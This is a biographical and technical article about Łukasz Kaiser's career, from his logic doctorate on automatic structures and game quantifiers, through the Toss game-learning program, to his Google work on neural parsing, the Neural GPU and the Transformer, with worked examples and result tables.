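# Łukasz Kaiser: a career from mathematical logic to the Transformer and reasoning models

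## Studies in Wrocław and a doctorate in logic at Aachen, to 2010

Łukasz Kaiser is a Polish computer scientist who moved from mathematical logic to machine learning. With seven others, he co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. He studied at the University of Wrocław and took his doctorate at RWTH Aachen University in Germany in 2008. According to RWTH Aachen's page *Łukasz Kaiser*, he held a permanent research post from 2010 at LIAFA, a computer science laboratory in Paris. In *Learning Powerful Models*, a talk at OpenAI, Kaiser (2025) recalled joining Google towards the end of 2013. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and helped build its first reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer.

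Artificial intelligence has long had a logical approach and a neural one, and Kaiser has worked in both. In a logical system, people write facts and rules in a formal language, and a program derives what follows. The answers come with a proof, but they cover only what somebody managed to state. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which start out random and are adjusted during training using many examples. It can learn things that nobody knows how to write as rules, such as what makes a translation sound right, but its answers come without proof. Kaiser's doctoral work was on the theoretical side of the logical approach. He studied which questions about infinite objects a machine can answer with certainty.

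### From Wrocław to Aachen

The University of Wrocław (2024) described Kaiser as a graduate in both computer science and mathematics when it congratulated him on a prize. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Łukasz Kaiser*, an undated biography from his Aachen years, lists a master's thesis in each subject. The mathematics thesis is titled "On the extensions of approximative density", and the computer science thesis is titled "Confluence of Right Ground Term Rewriting Systems is Decidable". RWTH Aachen's *Publications*, a list of his work in logic, includes a 2005 conference paper with the same title as the computer science thesis.

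A term rewriting system is a set of rules for replacing one expression with another, such as replacing x + 0 with x. The system is confluent if different sequences of replacements starting from the same expression can always be continued to a common result. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary system is confluent, but Kaiser showed that one exists for systems in which the right-hand side of every rule contains no variables. This condition excludes the rule that replaces x + 0 with x.

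At Aachen he joined the group of Erich Grädel, a logician who works on the mathematical foundations of computer science. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Lukasz Kaiser* lists Grädel as his doctoral advisor. Kaiser's dissertation, *Logic and games on automatic structures* (2008), is 144 pages long.

### Addition as a job for a small machine

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects and their relations, using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". For example, the first-order sentence "For every x there exists a y such that y + y = x" is false for the natural numbers, because no natural number added to itself gives 1. A computer cannot in general settle such sentences by trying numbers, since there are infinitely many. A class of questions is decidable if one algorithm can always answer them correctly. The thesis deals with a family of infinite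 structures whose first-order questions are decidable.

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one by one and accepts or rejects the input. In an automatic structure, words (strings of symbols from a finite alphabet) represent the elements, and finite automata check the relations. *Logic and Games on Automatic Structures* (Kaiser 2011), the book version of the thesis, gives the standard example of the natural numbers with addition. The automaton checks sums by the column addition that children learn at school.

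For example, the numbers in 3 + 1 = 4 can be written in binary with the lowest digit first. Padded with zeros to equal length, 3 is 110, 1 is 100 and 4 is 001. The automaton reads one digit from each word at a time.

| Column | Carry before | First two digits plus carry | Correct third digit | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

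The third digit is right in every column and no carry remains at the end, so the automaton accepts. For 3 + 1 = 5, the first column would be (1,1,1). Its third digit should be 0, so the automaton would reject. The automaton needs three states: carry 0, carry 1 and error. It doesn't store the numbers, so these states work for numbers of any length.

One can build an automaton for any first-order formula piece by piece, starting from automata for the basic relations. For "and", the new automaton runs two automata in parallel and accepts when both accept. For "not", one swaps the accepting and rejecting states. For "there exists a y", one deletes y's digits from the columns, and the new automaton tracks the set of states the old one could have reached with some choice of the missing digits. An automaton with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets, so the new one is finite. "For all y" means "there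 is no y for which not", so it can be built from "not" and "there exists".

The false sentence above shows how the method works. In y + y = x, a digit d of y contributes 2d to its column, so the matching digit of x must equal the old carry, and the new carry is d. The carry starts at 0, so the lowest digit of x must be 0, while the later digits can be anything. Once y is deleted, the automaton therefore accepts exactly the even numbers. Negation turns it into an automaton for the odd numbers, and the original sentence is true only if this last automaton accepts nothing. The test is to look for a path from the start state to an accepting state in the automaton's finite diagram. The word 1 follows such a path, so the sentence is false.

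Kaiser, Rubin and Bárány (2008), in *Cardinality and Counting Quantifiers on Omega-Automatic Structures*, trace the idea to a 1983 paper by B. R. Hodgson and to later work by Khoussainov and Nerode and by Blumensath and Grädel. The method has limits. The automata can grow exponentially again and again as quantifiers are added, and no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the computation needed for all formulas. Nor can the method handle arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, because first-order questions about the natural numbers are then undecidable.

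### Formulas as games

Kaiser used games to study how much one can add to first-order logic before the method stops working. Paul Lorenzen in the 1950s, and later Jaakko Hintikka, treated a formula as a contest between a Verifier, who tries to show that it is true, and a Falsifier, who tries to show that it is false. The Verifier chooses at every "or" and "there exists", and the Falsifier chooses at every "and" and "for all". For "every x has a larger y", for example, the Falsifier names a number and the Verifier answers with the next one. A formula is true exactly when the Verifier has a winning strategy.

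On an infinite structure, a single move in this game means picking one of infinitely many elements, which is awkward for an algorithm. But the elements of an automatic structure are words, and players can spell words out. Kaiser's "game quantifier", which he had first published in 2006, makes them do so. The Verifier writes the first letter of x, the Falsifier the first letter of y, the Verifier the second letter of x, and so on. In symbols, a formula φ(x, y) under this quantifier means

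∃a₀ ∀b₀ ∃a₁ ∀b₁ … φ(a₀a₁…, b₀b₁…).

The words may be infinite, like the digits of a real number. An automaton on an infinite word never reaches the end, so whether it accepts depends on which states it visits infinitely often. The ordinary quantifier "there exists x" is the special case in which φ does not depend on y.

The extra power is easiest to see in an example from the book, which uses two different words, u and w, and two more different words, s and t. The Verifier must write s if the Falsifier writes u, and t if the Falsifier writes w. As long as s and t agree, the Verifier can put off the choice. If u and w differ before s and t do, the Falsifier has to choose first and the Verifier wins. The formula therefore holds exactly when s and t share a longer beginning than u and w do, so it compares lengths without containing any explicit reference to length.

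The logic stays decidable because the new quantifier, like the ordinary ones, can be applied to an automaton to produce another automaton. The conversion starts from an automaton for φ and, at each step, replaces the letters of x and y with the instruction "for some letter of x, and for every letter of y, continue from the next state". The result is an alternating automaton, which has both kinds of branching. By a known theorem, it has an equivalent ordinary automaton that is at most doubly exponentially larger, so the construction can continue as before.

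How much the game quantifier adds to first-order logic depends on the structure. Kaiser proved that, on the finite and infinite words over 0 and 1 with only the relations "ends in 0" and "ends in 1", the quantifier can define every relation that an automaton can check, whereas first-order logic alone cannot. On richer structures, where first-order logic can already define all these relations, the quantifier adds nothing. With equality as the only relation, no formula can single out the infinite word aaa…, even with the game quantifier, because exchanging a and b in the first position of every word preserves everything the logic can define but turns aaa… into baaa….

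Turning a whole formula into one letter-by-letter game requires hiding some moves from some players. In "there exists x such that for all y", x has to be settled before y, but a player who writes x one letter at a time could watch y as it appears and adapt. Kaiser's solution has two opposing coalitions with a player for each level of quantifier. A player on level 3 sees only the moves on levels 1 to 3. If the players move in strict alternation, one coalition always has a winning strategy and an algorithm can determine which. Without strict alternation, no such algorithm exists. Kaiser proved this by encoding the Post correspondence problem, a standard undecidable puzzle in which one is given two numbered lists of words and must determine whether some sequence of numbers spells out the same text from both.

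### Blumensath's question

Some structures with presentations on infinite words are countable, meaning that their elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are enough finite words to name the elements of any such structure, but it was less clear whether automata could still check the relations after the renaming. Achim Blumensath had raised this question in his 1999 diploma thesis at Aachen. Kaiser, his Aachen colleague Vince Bárány, and Sasha Rubin, then at the University of Auckland, showed that automata could.

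Their 2008 paper extends first-order logic with the quantifiers "there exist infinitely many", "there exist uncountably many" and "the number of x is finite and leaves remainder k on division by m". Kuske and Lohrey had shown that the logic remains decidable with these additions if exactly one infinite word names each element. The problem is hard when many infinite words name the same element, because the number of words can then differ from the number of elements.

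Kaiser and colleagues say that two infinite words have equal ends if they differ in only finitely many places. They show how to compute from the automata a number C such that a formula picks out countably many elements exactly when there are C words for which each of these elements has a name with the same end as one of the words. If C words suffice, the set is countable because only countably many words share an end with any given word. If C words are not enough, they take words with different ends and use Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees order in any large enough colouring, to find two whose corresponding blocks have the same effect on the automata. After some adjustment, choosing each block from either word produces uncountably many different elements that satisfy the formula.

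The 2008 version applied the last step to any two splicing patterns that differ infinitely often. In the book, Kaiser restricted it to pairs in which each pattern takes infinitely many blocks where the other does not, and added a coding trick to show that there are still uncountably many such patterns.

Every element of a countable structure therefore has a name with one of finitely many tails, and the tails can be periodic, like 010101…. A finite beginning and a note of which tail follows are enough to identify the element. Choosing the smallest such description gives each element a single name, and an earlier construction by Blumensath converts these names into finite words. An algorithm can carry out the whole translation.

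The theorem also implies that the countable atomless Boolean algebra (an algebra in which every non-zero element splits into smaller ones) has no presentation on infinite words, since earlier work had shown that it has none on finite words. An uncountable algebra with the same first-order theory does have a presentation on infinite words, though. Some uncountable structures have no presentation that gives each element a single name; Hjorth, Khoussainov, Montalbán and Nies had just found an example.

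### The Beth Prize and the last Aachen years

In 2009 the thesis won the E. W. Beth Dissertation Prize of FoLLI, the Association for Logic, Language and Information. According to FoLLI's *Past winners of the Beth Prize*, Kaiser shared it with Emmanuel Chemla of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, whose thesis was on presuppositions and scalar implicatures, which are things speakers take for granted or imply without saying. According to the foreword to Kaiser's book, the prize committee, chaired by Valentin Goranko, praised his thesis for solving "several open problems, some of them in a surprising way", and for its depth, originality and rigour. The committee singled out the game quantifier, the model-checking games and the complete description of which quantifiers can be added without defining relations that automata cannot check. It also cited the theorem on countable structures and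 a group of results on monadic second-order logic, a stronger language that can describe sets of elements as well as single ones.

The dissertation prize citation mentions only Kaiser, but some of the work it describes was joint. The theorem on countable structures came from his paper with Rubin and Bárány, and he credits the results on second-order logic to work with Bárány and Alexander Rabinovich.

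He stayed at Aachen as a researcher until 2010, working mostly on games and logic with colleagues there, according to RWTH Aachen's list. With Diana Fischer and Grädel he devised games for a logic whose formulas take numerical values instead of just true or false. With Holtmann and Wolfgang Thomas he studied how far ahead a player needs to see the opponent's moves in an infinite game. In his 2025 talk, Kaiser called automata theory "a far less busy field" than AI and said a researcher could leave it for a few years and return to find the same problems still open. He was also interested in structure rewriting, where a move replaces one part of a structure with another. He published alone on the subject in 2009, and in 2010 he and Łukasz Stafiniak presented games of this kind at a conference on artificial general intelligence.

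## A research post in Paris and a program that learned board games from video, 2010 to 2013

Kaiser moved to Paris during 2010. He gave his affiliation as Aachen in *Games with Structured States* (Kaiser 2010), a seminar talk at LIAFA, but as CNRS and LIAFA in *Playing Games when States have Rich Structure* (Kaiser 2010), a talk at another Paris meeting that year. LIAFA was a laboratory run jointly by CNRS, France's national research organisation, and Université Paris Diderot. It had about 110 members and five teams, one of which worked on automata. *LIAFA* (2013), a report by AERES, the agency that then evaluated French public research, placed the laboratory among the best in the country for theoretical computer science. The evaluators worried that many members were isolated in an ivory tower, and urged them not to neglect applications, programming and experiments.

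Kaiser continued to prove theorems there. In 2012 he, Faried Abu Zaid and Grädel showed that the field of real numbers is not ω-automatic, meaning that no way of naming the reals with infinite words lets finite automata check both addition and multiplication. Undecidability rules out the natural numbers with both operations, but that argument fails for the reals because Alfred Tarski had shown that their first-order questions are decidable even with multiplication. The publication list at RWTH Aachen also has papers from these years on games with counters and on systems that mix discrete steps with continuous change. The last two entries date from 2015, after he had left for Google.

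### Intelligence as a search for programs

Kaiser was interested in AI before he took the Paris post. While at Aachen, he wrote the chapter "Program Search as a Path to Artificial General Intelligence" for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). The editors used "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that can learn to solve many kinds of problems, including ones its builders did not foresee.

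Kaiser argued that any method for solving a problem amounts to a program, so a practical way of finding programs with given properties would be a way to create AI. Someone first states in logic what the program must do, such as sort a pack of cards. A search then goes through all programs and all proofs up to length 1, then up to length 2, and so on, until it reaches a proof that some program meets the requirement. The search will find a provably correct program if one exists, but otherwise it never stops.

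The search would take too long, because there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and 100 bits is very short for a program. Kaiser proposed running two processes in parallel. One solves incoming problems, while the other uses the same search to look for a faster search algorithm, testing candidates on past problems and similar ones. Each improvement replaces the old version. But the slow version still has to find the first improvement, and Kaiser conceded that "even with the best computers we would have to wait very long". He also said that the theory was already well known. Much of the chapter describes a more modest proposal, a programming language that would let people write programs in nearly natural language and reason about them semi-automatically.

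### Toss

With Łukasz Stafiniak of the University of Wrocław, Kaiser built Toss, an open-source program for defining and playing games. Toss belongs to the field of general game playing, in which a program receives a game's rules in a formal language and must play without further human help. In *Playing General Structure Rewriting Games* (Kaiser and Stafiniak 2010), they objected that programs in the field's competition depended on narrow board-game tricks and that the competition's language could not express continuous motion. Their own model could also describe continuous motion, such as a cat chasing a mouse across a plane.

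A position in Toss is a set of objects with relations between them. In tic-tac-toe, the objects are the nine squares. The relation R links each square to the next one in its row, and C does the same for columns. A move marks an empty square with P for one player or Q for the other. A diagonal step is one step along a row followed by one step along a column, so it can be defined from R and C as D(x, y) = ∃z (R(x, z) ∧ C(z, y)).

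To choose a move, the 2010 version played many quick simulated games and spent more of them on moves that had done well so far. It then searched the results for simple formulas that picked out good positions. In Breakthrough, where each side tries to get a piece to the far row, it found a formula meaning "beat if possible". In Gomoku, where five in a line wins, the formulas favoured stones near those already on the board. With these crude hints, Toss won between 73% and 82% of its games against the same program without them, depending on the game and the colour it played.

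A year later, Toss could derive such judgements from the rules alone. *First-Order Logic with Counting for General Game Playing* (Kaiser and Stafiniak, 2011) turned the winning condition into a score that gives credit for partly meeting it. The paper's example is tic-tac-toe without diagonals. Each piece earns 1/8 towards a row and 1/8 towards a column, each neighbouring pair adds 1/4, and each line of three adds 1. Two pieces side by side are therefore worth 3/4, and two in opposite corners are worth 1/2.

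They tested the method against Fluxplayer, another general game player. Toss won 95% of its Breakthrough games. In Connect4, where players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four, Toss lost 75% of the games when the search depth was fixed. When the depth could vary, it won 45% and lost 20%. Every game of Gomoku ended in a tie.

The larger aim was to show a robot any board game and have it play well. In *Towards AGGI Demo*, their slides for a 2011 conference, Kaiser and Stafiniak called this "Artificial General Game Intelligence" and described it as "not yet AGI but near!" The slides also list the project's limitations: it had no robot, the program learned from screenshots because its vision algorithms were too weak, and the program could derive only simple constraints from examples.

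### From video to a grid

According to Toss's news log, work on recognising games from video began on 10 December 2011. By 22 January 2012 the program had learned Breakthrough, Pawn Whopping (a game with only chess pawns), Connect4 and Gomoku. Kaiser described the system in *Learning Games from Videos Guided by Descriptive Complexity* (Kaiser 2012), a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Descriptive complexity measures how hard a problem is by the logic needed to describe it.

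The first stage uses standard image processing. The program detects edges in each frame and finds the straight lines that form the board. It treats squares without piece edges as empty and groups the pieces on the other squares by colour. Frames with a hand in them are unreliable, so the program discards any frame with telltale edges at the corners of the board. It also discards any frame with more than two changes of marking. It then determines each position by a majority vote among the remaining frames.

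The result is a grid like the one for tic-tac-toe, this time with both diagonals supplied as relations. C(y, x) means that x is the square directly above y. The formula

¬∃y C(y, x)

then reads "there is no square y that x is directly above". For the centre of a 3 × 3 board, the square below it is such a y, so ∃y C(y, x) is true and its negation is false. For a bottom corner no y will do, so the formula is true. It holds for the three squares of the bottom row and for no others, although the program has no built-in notion of a bottom row. Swapping the variables inside C gives the top row.

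### The search for a formula

To learn what winning means, the program needs positions in which a player has won and positions in which that player has not. It looks for a formula that is true of all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Many formulas may fit, so Kaiser fixed an order of preference. Formulas with fewer variables come first, and when the number of variables is the same, those with fewer nested quantifiers come first. At each level the program starts with the weakest logic, which has only "there exists" and requires every new square to be linked to one already mentioned. Next it allows "for all" under the same restriction, and finally it drops the restriction.

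For each logic, the program works out everything the logic can express about each square, or group of squares, in the negative positions. It then looks in each positive position for a square or group whose description occurs in none of the negative ones. If every positive position has one, the program deletes the unnecessary parts of these descriptions and joins them with "or". Otherwise it tries the next logic.

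In one of Kaiser's examples, two Breakthrough boards are identical except that the first has a white piece in the last row. Both boards contain white pieces, and both contain squares with nothing above them. Only the first has a square that fits both descriptions, and the program returns

∃x (W(x) ∧ ∀y ¬C(x, y)),

or "some white piece has no square above it".

First-order formulas can detect patterns only within a fixed distance and cannot express "in the same row" on boards of every size. To describe lines of pieces, Kaiser therefore added an operator for taking exactly m steps of the same kind. From four positions that yellow had won and four that yellow had not, the program worked out the winning condition for Connect4. Yellow wins if one can take three steps in one direction, each from one yellow piece to another.

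The program learns moves by comparing successive positions. In Connect4 it finds only two kinds of move, an empty square turning red and an empty square turning yellow. This is too permissive because a piece has to fall to the lowest free square. Kaiser therefore also recorded illegal moves. The program marks the square that changes and runs the same search on legal and illegal cases. From one example of each, it derives the rule that a yellow piece must lie directly below the marked square. The real rule also allows a red piece or the edge of the board there, and the program needs more legal examples to add those cases.

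Preferring weak logics also saves time. An 8 × 8 board has 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, most of them unlinked and useless for telling positions apart. When Kaiser tried the search without the weaker logics, he stopped it after several hours. Even for tic-tac-toe, it produced formulas that were hard to read.

### Results and what Kaiser built in

Kaiser ran the tests on a laptop, using one processor core.

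| Game | Videos | Of these, illegal moves | Video processing | Learning the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 5 | 0 | 48 s | 120 s |
| Connect4 | 25 | 4 | 68 s | 98 s |
| Gomoku | 17 | 0 | 41 s | 16 s |
| Pawn Whopping | 12 | 6 | 74 s | 906 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 0 | 28 s | 8 s |

Pawn Whopping took 15 minutes because it needed about 6 GB of memory and the laptop had 4 GB. All the videos of a game together lasted roughly two minutes, or about five seconds each for Connect4. Phys.org's *Computer turns into boardgame master of all it surveys* (2012) incorrectly reported that the system learned from "two-minute videos".

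Toss played the learned games exactly as well as it played them from handwritten rules, which is good evidence that it had learned the rules correctly. This does not mean Toss was a stronger player than it had been against Fluxplayer the year before.

Kaiser's main claim was that the system needed very little background knowledge. An earlier program by Barbu, Narayanaswamy and Siskind needed over a dozen handwritten rules to learn tic-tac-toe, including the concept of a line and which player owns which piece. Kaiser said his system needed only rows, columns, diagonals and the ability to tell pieces apart.

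The vision stage also assumed a grid with coloured pieces on it, and castling in chess would have failed the test for reliable frames because it changes four squares at once. A person had to label each video as a win for one side, an unfinished or tied game, or an illegal move. Kaiser had also chosen the logics. The operator for repeated steps suits games about lines, and it was useful in three of the five games.

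He nevertheless conjectured that the method would generalise from board games to "various other situations". He based this on the time needed to search for a formula. For planar structures, which can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, a fixed number of variables is enough to tell any two apart, and the search time grows only polynomially with their size. Kaiser counted his boards as planar. Strictly, an 8 × 8 board with both diagonals is not, because it has 210 pairs of neighbouring squares and a planar graph on 64 points has at most 186 edges. This error has little effect on the argument, since rows and columns alone form a planar grid and suffice to define the diagonals. A bigger gap is that the argument assumes clean objects and relations without showing how to extract them from a video of a street or a kitchen, and all five tests were board games.

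Kaiser kept developing Toss, and in March 2013 he sped up the game learning with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a large logical formula true. The Toss log has an entry from 24 July 2013 on first tests of using such a solver to train convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across an image. He joined Google later that year and turned to neural networks, including ones that learned Atari games from the screen.

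## Google and the Transformer, 2013 to 2021

Kaiser joined Google in late 2013. In his 2025 talk, he said that he had been a fan of AI from an early age and at first wanted to build a brain with computers. He said he took his doctorate in logic because few people were then taking doctorates in neural networks, but machine learning later turned out to be the approach that worked. He did not discuss giving up his permanent post, and he may not have done so at once. A 2023 Financial Times feature, *Transformers*, describes him as a part-time CNRS academic when he worked on the Transformer in 2017, although his main papers from those years list only Google as his affiliation.

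It is less clear when he joined Google Brain, the company's deep learning research group. A paper from November 2015 lists him under "Google Brain". One from December 2014 lists him under "Google", but it lists all six authors that way, so he may already have been in the group.

### Recurrent networks and their two limits

The leading neural networks for language at the time were recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and combines this with a second vector, the state, which holds information from the text so far. Each step produces a new state and a probability for every possible next token. To translate English into French, the network reads the whole English sentence, then writes the French one token by token. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and two Google colleagues showed that this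 "sequence-to-sequence" method worked well. Kaiser called such networks the first models that were both powerful and learnable.

These networks have two limits. The state has a fixed size, so a sentence of 60 words has to fit into the same few hundred or thousand numbers as a sentence of six. Each state also depends on the one before, so the computer must process the words in order. This makes poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once.

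The first limit was familiar from Kaiser's earlier field. A computer stores each number to a fixed precision, so an RNN's fixed-size state can take only finitely many values. Strictly speaking, this makes the RNN a finite automaton. It has far more states than the three-state automaton that can check addition, and training sets its transitions, but both have the same kind of limit.

### Parsing as translation

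Kaiser's first major paper on neural networks dealt with parsing, the task of finding the grammatical structure of a sentence. Parsers usually had rules about trees built into them. Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, instead wrote each tree as a string of brackets and trained an RNN to translate English into that string. "The dog sleeps" becomes

(S (NP XX XX )NP (VP XX )VP )S

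where S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and each XX a word. Vinyals and Kaiser are credited with equal contributions.

A plain RNN trained on the standard set of about 40,000 hand-parsed sentences did badly, scoring below 70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and wrong brackets. So the team used an existing program, BerkeleyParser, to label about 7 million sentences from the web. Trained on those, the RNN scored 90.5, about the same as BerkeleyParser.

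The team then added attention, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had recently introduced for translation. Before writing each symbol, the parser now compared its current state with the stored state for every input word, turned the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and took the weighted average of the stored states. It therefore no longer had to fit the whole sentence into one vector. With attention, the network reached 88.3 when trained on the 40,000 sentences alone, and five such networks combined reached 90.5, against 90.4 for BerkeleyParser.

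When Vinyals and colleagues looked at the attention weights, they found that the network usually focused on one word at a time and moved right as it finished each word, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The network produced unbalanced brackets for only 25 of 1,700 test sentences.

Their best single network scored 92.5, a record at the time. It learned from 11 million sentences, nearly all web sentences for which two existing parsers had produced the same tree. The network contained no grammar, but most of its training trees came from parsers that did. The older parsers had also trained on much less data, so the record does not show that the network learned more from the same examples.

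### Learning to multiply

An RNN with attention can look back at its input, but it does a fixed amount of work per symbol, which is too little for long multiplication. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), Kaiser and Sutskever designed a network whose memory and number of steps both grow with the input.

They used automata to explain the difficulty. As in the addition example from Kaiser's book, a finite automaton can add two binary numbers if their digits arrive in aligned pairs. No finite automaton can multiply them this way, a result for which they cited Blumensath and Grädel, who had been Kaiser's doctoral advisor. They therefore gave the network the harder version of both tasks, with one number written after the other.

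The Neural GPU writes the whole input along one edge of a grid that is four cells wide and as long as the input. Each cell holds 24 numbers. At every step, all cells update at once, each using only its own contents and those of its neighbours. The number of steps equals the length of the input. Every cell uses the same update rule, so a rule that works on a short grid can also work on a long one.

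Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on numbers of up to 20 bits and tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. The table shows the share of test cases in which every output bit was correct. Other researchers designed the stack RNN, which is an RNN with an added memory.

| Task | Neural GPU | Stack RNN | RNN with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
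| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |

These are the best of 729 training runs with different settings and random starting weights. Usually only a few runs produced a network that worked at 2,000 bits. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, called the design fragile for this reason. All of their improved networks handled inputs 100 times longer than the training examples with less than 1% error.

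Even the successful networks had not fully learned multiplication. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) describes one that was nearly perfect on decimal numbers of up to 100 digits. It could multiply 2 by 2, but could fail when both 2s had many leading zeros. Random test numbers almost never have that many leading zeros, so ordinary testing would miss the fault. The evidence for the Neural GPU was a large number of correct answers, rather than proofs covering every input like those for the automata in Kaiser's thesis.

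Kaiser also worked on TensorFlow, Google's open-source library for machine learning, and was one of 40 authors of the 2015 paper describing it. A researcher describes a network as a series of operations on arrays of numbers, and TensorFlow calculates how to adjust the weights and runs the operations on whatever chips are available.

### How the Transformer works

In 2016 Kaiser and Samy Bengio extended the Neural GPU to translation. Other groups were also trying to process all the words of a sentence at once, mostly with convolutional networks. Each layer of these networks connects only nearby positions, so distant words could affect each other only through many layers.

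*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, in which words exchange information only through attention. Kaiser called attention the Transformer's "big new invention" in his talk, but his own parser had used it in 2014. The new step was to use attention without a recurrent or convolutional network around it.

Each position in the text produces three vectors, which the network computes from the position's current vector using learned weights. The query represents what the position is looking for, the key what it can be found by, and the value the information it passes on. The network multiplies a query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A high total means a good match. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is

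Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

A small example uses only the words "dog", "bone" and "it" from the sentence "The dog dropped the bone because it was tired". In this example, d is 4 and the query for "it" is (2, 0, 0, 0).

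| Word | Key | Query times key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| bone | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| it | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 0) |

The output for "it" is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (0, 0), or about (6.7, 0.9). The vector for "it" now contains a lot of information from "dog" and a little from "bone". In a real network, training determines all these numbers.

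The division by √d keeps the scores in a useful range. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum of their products has variance d. Without the division, typical scores for d = 64 would be around 8 or −8, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word. Small changes to the network's parameters would then have almost no effect on the output, and the network would learn slowly.

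Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these operations side by side in each layer, so that one could link a pronoun to its noun while another linked a verb to its object. With a single operation of the same total size, translation quality fell by 0.9 points. A small ordinary neural network then processes each position separately. The standard model has six such layers for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation. The writing layers also apply attention to the source sentence, and a mask blocks attention to later words in the translation.

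Attention alone ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. The team added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position.

### Speed and cost

During training, the correct translation is already known, so a Transformer can process all the words in it at once, while an RNN must process them one at a time. The Transformer loses this advantage when it generates text, because each new word depends on the words before it.

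The drawback of attention is that it compares every position with every other. For n tokens and vectors of length D, an attention layer takes on the order of n² × D operations and a recurrent layer n × D². With D = 512, as in the standard model, a 50-token sentence takes about 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with recurrence. At 5,000 tokens, attention takes about 13 billion and recurrence 1.3 billion. The two are equal when n = D, so the Transformer suited translation, where most sentences are short.

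The team measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of human ones.

| System | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier RNN system | 24.6 | 39.9 |
| Best earlier single system | 26.0 | 40.6 |
| Best earlier group of systems combined | 26.4 | 41.3 |
| Transformer, standard | 27.3 | 38.1 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 |

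The standard model trained for 12 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, and the large one for three and a half days. For English to German, the standard model beat every earlier system with about a seventh of the computation used by Google's RNN system. The large model used about as much computation as the RNN system for English to German, but only about a sixth as much for English to French. Its English-to-French score is slightly uncertain, because it appears as 41.8 in the paper's abstract and results table but as 41.0 in the text. The lower figure would still beat every earlier single system, but not the best combination of systems.

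The paper also tested the Transformer on parsing and compared it with Kaiser's 2014 RNN, among others. Trained on the 40,000 hand-parsed sentences, the Transformer scored 91.3 and the RNN 88.3. With millions of machine-parsed sentences added, the Transformer scored 92.7, against the 92.1 that the 2017 paper gives for the RNN. Kaiser later cited parsing as evidence that Transformers learn from less data, and the larger gap on the small dataset fits that claim. But the Transformer was also a much bigger network, with vectors of length 1,024 where the RNN had 256, so its design may not explain the whole improvement.

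The Transformer was not the best parser either. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that only one earlier model had done better, a recurrent network with grammar built in, which scored 93.3. But their own table includes a second, an RNN trained on several tasks at once, which scored 93.0 in a 2015 paper Kaiser co-wrote.

### Who did what

According to a note on the first page of the Transformer paper, its eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. The note also describes what each of them did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing RNNs with self-attention, in which the words of a text attend to one another. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled attention formula, the parallel attention operations and the method for marking positions. Niki Parmar built and tested many variants. Llion Jones wrote the initial code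 and worked on visualisations and running the models efficiently.

Kaiser and his intern Aidan Gomez, a student at the University of Toronto, designed parts of Tensor2Tensor, a software library built on TensorFlow, and implemented it. According to the note, the library replaced the earlier code, "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research". Kaiser was therefore a co-inventor of the Transformer, but Uszkoreit had the idea of relying on self-attention and Shazeer came up with the formula.

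The software mattered because the team reached the final design by testing many versions. "In deep learning, nothing is ever just about the equations," Uszkoreit told the Financial Times, which credits Shazeer with most of the tricks that made the model run well on GPUs. The newspaper also reports that the team formed from three groups that had been working separately on self-attention. Google released Tensor2Tensor as open source, so other researchers could train Transformers with the team's code.

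### Later work at Google

The Transformer was designed for translation, but in 2026 nearly all leading language models are based on it, as are many systems that generate images and video. Kaiser spent his remaining years at Google working on some of the Transformer's weaknesses and on ways for models to learn from less experience.

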